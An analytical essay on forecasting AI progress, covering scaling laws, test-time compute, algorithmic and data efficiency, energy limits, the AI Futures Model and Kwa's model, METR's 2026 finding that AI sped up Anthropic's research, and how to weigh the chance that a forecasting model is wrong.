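The Chinchilla formula has two inputs, *N* and *D*, and both are fixed once training ends. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 models, developers have made large gains from a third input, test-time compute. They teach models to reason at length before answering by using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses about a hundred times the computation of one that writes 100, with the same *N* and roughly the same *D*. CFG's *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall* describes this as a new paradigm of scaling.

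Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Developers now also use large amounts of compute on single problems. Genewein and colleagues include the 2026 proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up among the results that AI systems can reach only with such amounts. A forecaster in 2022 could have correctly predicted the loss of every later model and still have greatly underestimated what those models could do.

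Researchers already knew that using more test-time compute could improve performance. Caballero and colleagues fitted curves of an AI agent's performance against test-time compute in 2022, and Davidson's 2023 model allowed for the effect. But nobody had shown how well it would work for general language models, and forecasts based on training compute alone left it out.

### Does pre-training still follow the law?

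Reasoning models arrived as confidence in pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, was falling. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes the headlines in late 2024 that scaling was dead and the disappointment with OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Neither shows that the scaling law broke. The law predicts that increasing training compute tenfold from Chinchilla's level lowers the loss by less than 3%. A model can therefore follow the law exactly and still disappoint its buyers, especially if reasoning training is a cheaper way to improve models.

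The research published in 2026 mostly supports the law, with corrections. Lourie and colleagues found that it holds down to models of 4 million parameters if researchers tune them well. The bends that Zhao and Ren found are gradual, and their formulas predicted the results of held-out models in the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion parameters) with an average error of about 6%. These models are much smaller than today's largest, for which the public must rely mainly on developers' statements. According to the investor's blog post *Gemini 3 proves pretraining scaling laws intact*, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind saw "no walls in sight" after Gemini 3 in November 2025. But he credited better pre-training and post-training methods, so his statement is little evidence of what more compute alone would have done.

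Pre-training loss therefore probably still falls about as expected. What has changed is how much of the progress in AI depends on it.

### One efficiency factor, several processes

An influential estimate puts the total gain in algorithmic efficiency for language models between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments showed that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, could account for a 3,360-fold gain at the compute of large 2023 models. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's contributes 3.7, and everything else in their total contributes 2.6. Measured algorithmic progress therefore includes the gain from correcting a badly fitted scaling law.

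In a small training run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over a decade. The measured rate also depends on the point of comparison. Modern models that use only part of their network for each token gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. A forecaster who projects the 63% rate forward may correctly predict the lead over LSTMs but wrongly expect improvement on today's models.

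Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested improvements in training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. They combined model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two studies are compatible because developers had already adopted the transformer by 2019, and the transformer provides most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' study.

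Multiplying separate gains can overstate the total. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to 44, but the best data and design together improved efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. In small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that individual gains with a product of 21.7 came to 7.9 when combined.

Neither study settles how fast the leading systems improve, because both rely on small models. Patel and Han warn that filtering text may matter less for large ones. Epoch AI also points out that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests the improvement came more from data than from scale.

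### Data, chips and energy

According to the formula, a shortage of text would limit how far the loss can fall. If *D* stays at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the third term stays at 0.0752, and the loss cannot fall below 1.892 however large the model becomes. A developer with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute and enough text would reach 1.886. These figures assume that the model reads each piece of text once; rereading it helps somewhat. If model size and the amount of text grow in equal proportion, 10,000 times more compute requires a hundred times more text.

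Most of the data improvements that Patel and Han measured came from filtering the same copies of the web more carefully, and filtering cannot keep improving the data indefinitely. Developers also train on AI-generated text and on the results of models' own attempts at tasks, but nobody has published a good measurement of how far this can replace new human text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow, but not stop, an acceleration driven by AI research.

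Chips and money limit compute sooner than physics does. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require ten times more capacity each year, which he considers unrealistic. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, forecasts that models with 100 to 400 times the compute of the best deployed ones will arrive between 2029 and 2031, and that funding will mostly level off afterward.

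The physical constraint is energy. If a data centre draws power *P* for a time *t*, and each operation takes energy *e*, then it can perform at most

$$C_{\max} = \frac{P\,t}{e}$$

operations. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts and performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so *e* is about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules. A gigawatt for a hundred days then allows 1.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. A training run of 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP on such chips would take about 970 terawatt-hours, nearly a quarter of the electricity that the United States uses in a year.

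That limit follows from the conservation of energy, so no new idea can remove it, but *e* can fall. Thermodynamics sets a minimum of about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules for erasing one bit of information at room temperature. Today's chips are far above that minimum, even allowing for the many bits involved in each operation. The rate at which engineers approach it is a historical trend, like the yearly fall in the price of compute.

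Scaling exponents have even less basis in physics. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that they can change with how a network learns and how researchers prepare the data, and that the power-law form may be an artefact of the fitting. A forecast can use all of these quantities, but only the energy budget can rule out an outcome. Kelvin used an energy budget to argue against unlimited geological time.

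### What a compute slowdown would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* forecasts how AI's time horizon will grow if growth in compute slows. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that it grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over that period.

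In the model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, improves through experiments that use an amount of compute *X*, and it gets harder to improve as it rises:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\varphi} X^{\lambda}$$

Dividing by *A* gives its growth rate, which is proportional to *X<sup>λ</sup>*/*A<sup>φ</sup>*. For that rate to stay constant, *A* has to grow λ/φ times as fast as *X*. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at rate *g*, the growth rate of the time horizon is

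$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\varphi}\right) g$$

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. With ε constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

To test whether ε is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms, so if ε is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. Llama's larger models were trained on no more text than its smaller ones, and correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the figure to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times more training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer.

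The fit is good, but it covers just two model families and flattens slightly at the top. It also tests only ε. Comparing models that use the same algorithms cannot show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, which is the assumption that makes the predicted effect of a slowdown so large.

Under OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028, the model's forecast for AI that completes month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. For AI that completes them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, and AI that completes week-long tasks half the time arrives seven years late instead of two.

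All of this excludes a self-sustaining software feedback loop. In an appendix, the paper adds human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because the research staff grows by only 60% a year. If AI systems did the research and the effective workforce grew tenfold a year, the extra labour would make up for almost all of the lost compute growth, using the same equation and constants.

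## What did the AI Futures Model leave out, and how did it fare in 2026?

The AI Futures Model forecasts when AI will take over the work of AI researchers and how fast AI will improve after that. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published the model in December 2025. Unlike Cotra's model, it includes the effect of AI on AI research, but it leaves out data shortages, the automation of chip-making and the growth of the wider economy.

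The AI Futures Model's first serious test came in November 2026, when METR estimated how fast the AI company Anthropic was improving its models. The estimate implied that AI had sped up this progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, an effect that large had a probability of less than 4%. If METR is right, the model included the mechanism that mattered but made it too weak.

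### From task length to required compute

Cotra estimated the compute requirement from brains and evolution. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates it from METR's time horizons instead. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long skilled people take to do each one. It then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

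Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the AI's time horizon at 50% success, and *k* sets how sharply success falls on longer tasks.

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. A forecaster has to guess what time horizon such an AI would have. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, first chose three years, meaning the AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human three years. The model extends the trend of time horizon against effective compute until it reaches that length, which gives the requirement *R* in the formula for years to wait.

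Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon is one hour today and the Automated Coder needs a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 11 doublings. If the first takes *d* months and each later one takes *g* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

$$d\,\frac{1-g^{\,n}}{1-g}\ \text{months}$$

or simply *nd* months when *g* is 1. (The model counts doublings against effective compute instead of months, but the arithmetic is the same.) With a first doubling of four months, the results are as follows.

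| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months to gain 11 doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 27 |
| The same | 44 |
| 10% longer | 74 |

The three rows start from the same horizon and the same current growth rate. The authors favour doublings that get shorter because they expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length, which would require an infinite time horizon. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only 40 months. When Kokotajlo switched to doublings of constant length, his date for the Automated Coder became five years later, 2034.

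The model draws *g* at random, as it does other numbers, but *g* determines whether the trend is exponential or faster than exponential, which is a question about the model's form. The simulation can cover both possibilities only because somebody thought of both, as with the switch between battery and wall socket.

The measurements are also less regular than the formula assumes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons between 2 and 30 minutes may therefore come from the scale rather than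 from faster improvement in AI systems.

A different problem is that horizons are hard to measure on long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR had few tasks that long. At longer horizons, it also becomes unclear what the number means, because all the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, as METR (2026) pointed out in a note on its limits, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

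### The feedback loop and the omissions

Unlike a simple extrapolation of when the Automated Coder will arrive, the AI Futures Model accounts for a possible slowdown in the growth of compute and research staff, and for AI speeding up research before it can do all the coding.

In the model, once coding is automated, research taste limits progress. This is the ability to choose promising directions, pick experiments and learn from them. The second milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. After that, AI systems improve themselves. Their progress may speed up because better taste gets more from each experiment, or fizzle out because new ideas become harder to find. With Eli Lifland's median parameters, if only research taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In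 38% of his simulations, the doublings get shorter.

The authors name several things that the model leaves out:

- It has no separate account of training data. Progress in data simply keeps pace with progress in algorithms.
- AI does not design or manufacture better chips in the model, and does not enlarge the economy that pays for them.
- Researchers with abundant AI labour cannot switch to projects that need less compute.
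- Compute for experiments is assumed to be the bottleneck, so the model may miss limits on how fast a sequence of steps can go.

Lifland thought modelling data would move the forecast somewhat later. He expected the second and third omissions to matter after AI had taken over research, when they would speed up progress. All four omissions are known mechanisms, so a critic can argue about the size of their effects. Lifland and Kokotajlo also adjusted their personal forecasts for errors they could not name.

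The forecasters' earlier model, from April 2025, had software improving at a constant exponential rate without getting any harder to improve, and they "didn't realize this implicit assumption" until later. The model also left out compute for experiments, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before AI could do all the coding. Fixing these problems and updating other inputs moved the central date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from reducing AI's modeled effect on research before coding was fully automated.

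### Kwa's model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a model with eight parameters in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa objected that the larger model was far too sensitive to the parameter for whether time horizon doublings get easier, which could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle that parameter's value, and left them out of the smaller model.

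The model consists of two equations. The first gives the growth rate of *S*, the efficiency of AI software:

$$\frac{1}{S}\,\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{C^{\zeta}}{S^{\beta}}\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}$$

*L* is the amount of human research labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so when AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and compute, and β makes software harder to improve as it gets better.

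The second equation turns effective compute, *CS*, into automation:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E/CS)^{v}}$$

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly the fraction rises from zero towards one. The two equations form a feedback loop like Davidson's.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. The model is deliberately conservative. In the model, AI never does all the research and doesn't develop superhuman judgement as a separate skill. The model also ignores effects on the wider economy. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

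Past data offered no good test of this. Automation was minimal before 2025, so earlier data contained almost none of the effect the model was built to predict.

### Faster coding, shorter forecasts

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast twice before November. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two. He suspected that time horizons had been growing quickly because companies were expanding reinforcement learning faster than they could sustain.

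The growth had continued by April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. He based the first change on measurements and the second on how impressive he found Opus 4.6. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

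The August revision changed more of the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers) as alternatives to the time horizon for setting the compute requirement. Coding uplift is their favourite.

A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain above one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

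$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. The present speed-up was very uncertain, however. A METR experiment found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of four.

The three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat reassuring. But the methods only set the compute needed for the Automated Coder, and all three fed into the same model of how AI speeds up research, so their agreement did not test that model. After weighing everything, the authors gave these dates for the Automated Coder, assuming developers go as fast as they can.

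| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### The test in November

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR staff would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

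The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index's growth rate rose by an estimated factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

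METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7 (2<sup>0.8</sup>), the figure that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took from METR's findings in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. With Kokotajlo's August parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, the model had given a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026.

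Kwa's equations have 25 fewer parameters and are easier to understand, but they would very probably have missed it too. AI multiplies the speed of software progress by (1/(1 − *f*))<sup>α</sup>, where *f* is the share of research tasks AI can do. If each parameter is set to the middle of the range Kwa gave and growth continues at the January rate, *f* reaches about 56% by November 2026, and software improves only 1.2 times as fast as it would without AI. Setting all these parameters to their most favourable extremes raises that to about 1.8.

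Under the model, the result had a one-tailed probability of just under 4%, which puts it near the edge of a 95% interval. Calculated forecasts have missed such intervals far more often than one time in twenty, so this miss is unusual only by the model's own standard. How surprising it is also depends on which estimate of the speed-up is used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If the estimate of 1.4 for all developers is closer to the truth, and AI accounts for 80% of that speed-up, the AI speed-up is about 1.3 and Greenblatt's forecast was nearly right.

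### The new forecasts

Five days after METR published, everyone who wrote the November update expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
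|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain acceleration | 2027 |
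| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and needs the most caution. It keeps the model and its parameter distributions but discards every simulation that does not match METR's estimate. This is the correct way to learn from a surprise if the model has the right form. Otherwise, the remaining simulations may match for the wrong reason, just as the friend who trusted the battery model had to conclude that the battery was enormous. In the typical remaining simulation, AI's research judgement had reached the level of a median human researcher by September 2026. Also requiring the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the dates later, because it implied slower growth.

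Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her 2020 model had forecast transformative AI in 2052. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that faster AI research does not show that AI will soon surpass experts in everything else. People who expect slow progress often think AI will lack data from other fields. METR did not examine the step from faster AI research to expertise in other fields, and the AI Futures Model treats it as one more milestone on the same path. The model's developers had acknowledged in December that they converted research ability into general ability only very roughly.

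### A wrong number or a wrong structure?

Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the model's parameters and its form, and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates for change is how the model treats AI that has nearly automated coding. The model estimates how much such AI speeds up research by drawing a curve between present-day AI and the Automated Coder. Unlike the curve's height, which is a parameter, its shape is an assumption about the model's form. They had good reasons for replacing a more optimistic shape in December, but the correction seems to have moved the model's answer further from the truth, as the better melting point for rock did with Kelvin's estimate.

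In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks the first link was much stronger than he had expected, because only about two years' worth of progress on the capabilities index produced a large increase in useful labour. In a model that already includes this link, this would be an error in the estimate of its strength.

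The second link depends on how much a shortage of compute for experiments limits the gains from extra labour. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that more labour barely helps. Davidson changed his mind only slightly on this point, since compute could still stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. A milder bottleneck than the model assumed would again mean a wrong parameter value, but a ceiling that appears only later would reveal an error in the model's structure if its formula does not allow for one.

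Some of the progress may not have come from AI. METR thought that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot tell what those factors were. Davidson treats their contribution as modest evidence that research effort produced more progress than he had thought, which would mean that a number in the model's third link was wrong. If the cause was instead something the model does not represent, such as a new source of training data, the model's structure would be wrong.

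Tadepalli suggests that compute for experiments was a likely driver of the acceleration. METR's staff ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation, but a company can also use compute to run more experiments. The AI Futures Model includes experiment compute, so if Tadepalli is right, the model had a wrong input, and AI would account for less of the acceleration.

Missing a one-off jump in capabilities would be a structural error. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic's capabilities having jumped once, with its model Mythos, while the rate of progress stayed the same before and after. In that case, a forecaster who fits a steeper line to the data will mistake the jump for continuing faster growth. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7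 to 1.9, though they cover only a short period.

None of these explanations requires an unknown process. Davidson had modelled the effect of AI on AI research in 2023, and the AI Futures Project had made it central to its model. The most likely error is in the estimated strength of this effect, which someone with the right data could have measured. Anthropic apparently had such data. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company reported publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. The AI Futures Project published its forecast that month without this figure.

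### How far to trust the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe what was missing. But its staff wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on the judgement of people who saw the evidence and were still very uncertain.

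In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that AI is much less capable in real work than on benchmarks. At 80% success, the time horizons inferred from the same models' benchmark scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure. That figure works out at 12 minutes.

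A constant 33-fold gap would mainly delay the forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months. But Naam says the gap is widening, because the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, a forecast that extends the benchmark trend would have both the wrong starting point and the wrong growth rate for real work.

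One weakness of the internal figures, which Naam discusses among the objections, is that some real requests may be impossible for anyone to complete. METR explains in its note on time horizons that if 2% of the tasks in a test are faulty, every model's 99% horizon is zero. For the same reason, if a fifth of the requests inside a company are impossible, no AI can have an 80% horizon above zero there. Naam's comparison also includes little data from Anthropic, the company whose progress METR measured, because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

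Benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, and companies can train AI on such tasks with reinforcement learning. But it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a new training method, and the agents did poorly.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in an update on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that judgement lags behind coding. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

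These results fit badly with the simulations that gave February 2027, in which AI already had the research judgement of a median researcher. The mismatch may arise because Anthropic's unreleased models are better than the public ones METR tested, or because designing evaluations is only one kind of research. A simpler explanation is that AI sped up research mainly by writing code and running experiments, while people still chose most of the directions. In that case, the model's estimate of the present speed-up could be right while its date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is too early, because AI in the surviving simulations has a skill that real AI still lacks.

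## How much probability should a forecaster give to the model being wrong?

To allow for an error in the model, forecasters need to estimate the chance that the model is wrong and the chance of the event in that case. Past error rates suggest roughly 10 to 30% for the first. Forecasters have very little evidence for the second, which can matter just as much. Doubt about a model widens a forecast toward both earlier and later dates, so forecasters need a further reason to move the central date.

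### The chance that an argument is sound

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe, *A* the statement that the argument is sound, and ¬*A* the statement that it is not. Then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

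If there is a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe given a flaw, the chance of both is one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure in the safety report, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

To estimate *P*(¬*A*), Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted only about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Even this is a lower bound for serious flaws, because many never lead to a retraction. For arithmetic errors, they use evidence from hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the time even though a patient's life may depend on it. Risk analysts are probably more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude,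 so Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess.

They also break soundness into three conditions. The background theory *T* and the model *M* must both be adequate, and the calculation *C* must be correct:

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

The historical record could in principle help with each factor, but only if historians know why past arguments failed. Ord and colleagues class Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as a failure of theory, because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity. But Perry's calculation shows that the model failed, since he got an age of billions of years using the theory Kelvin already had.

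#### The colliders

In 1999 physicists estimated the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, would create a form of "strange matter" that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. They put the risk below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

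The safety case did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that high-energy particles from space have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. But nobody could observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so fixing this flaw did not raise the estimate.

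The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano concluded in 2008 that any black holes produced by the larger collider at CERN posed no significant risk, but they gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a figure as an overall probability.

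Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept a thousand expected deaths for the experiment, and the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then *P*(*X* | ¬*A*) × *P*(¬*A*) must be below 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, but conceded that "we really have very little idea" what that chance is.

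If an argument is flawed, one natural guide is the probability that a well-informed person would have given before reading it. A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence without giving a reason for alarm. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of someone who calculates the chance that Bob will win a lottery. The calculation may be wrong because the lottery may be fixed, but there is no more reason to think it is fixed for Bob than for anyone else, so this doubt doesn't change his chance of winning.

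Some people objected that Ord and colleagues' reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that nothing links a pencil to the end of the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to cause disaster than not dropping it. The Large Hadron Collider differs because physicists had described specific ways it might do harm, and the safety argument had to lower their probability from small to almost zero.

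Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take the figure of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

### From disasters to dates

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw in the model hardly affects the moderate probabilities that most forecasts of AI progress give. Ord and colleagues note that it might change 10% to 10.001%. But forecasting models fail far more often than journals retract papers, so the correction for a possible flaw can still be large.

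Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. Suppose a forecaster gives the model an 80% chance of being right, and thinks that if it is wrong, the chance of transformative AI by 2031 is 30%. The combined probability is

$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.14$$

The adjustment to the model's probability, *p*, is *w*(*q* − *p*), where *w* is the weight on the model being wrong and *q* is the probability of the event in that case. Here it is 0.2 × 0.2, or four percentage points. If *q* equals *p*, as in the lottery, the adjustment is zero whatever the weight. The table shows the chance by 2031 for other values.

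| Chance that the model is wrong | 5% if it is wrong | 30% if it is wrong | 60% if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 12% | 15% |
| 20% | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| 40% | 8% | 18% | 30% |

#### Choosing the weight

Past error rates give some guidance on *w*. Calculated forecasts have missed their 95% intervals between about one time in six and one time in two. Suppose that a sound model misses 5% of the time, as it should, and that a wrong one always misses. Then the overall miss rate *m* is 0.05(1 − *w*) + *w*, which gives

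$$w = \frac{m - 0.05}{0.95}$$

A miss rate of one in six implies a weight of 12%, one in three implies 30%, and one in two implies 47%. The outcome sometimes falls inside a wrong model's interval by luck, which would make these weights too low. But some of the misses came from models that had the right form but the wrong inputs. A forecaster who has already entered generous ranges for the inputs has allowed for those misses and needs less weight for the rest. For an AI forecast, a weight of 10 to 30% is defensible. Cotra's catch-all weight of 10% was at the low end of that range.

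#### Choosing the fallback

If *q* is the forecast someone would make without the model, the forecaster has to decide whose forecast to use. In the December 2025 post that introduced its model, the AI Futures Project lists some candidate forecasts for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. An average of two forecasting websites gave a 50% chance by 2030. A forecaster who uses the websites might put *q* for 2031 near 60%, while one who uses the survey's later date might choose 5%. With 20% weight on the model being wrong, the first reports 20% and the second 9%.

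The view a forecaster falls back on in case the model is wrong is itself a forecast and needs its own justification. Yudkowsky makes this point through satire in his essay on biological anchors, much of which is an imaginary dialogue. A character called Humbali insists that anyone unsure of a forecast should move it towards the reasonable view, which turns out to be the view he and his friends hold. When Yudkowsky asks whether he should also defer to the average person in the street, Humbali is horrified.

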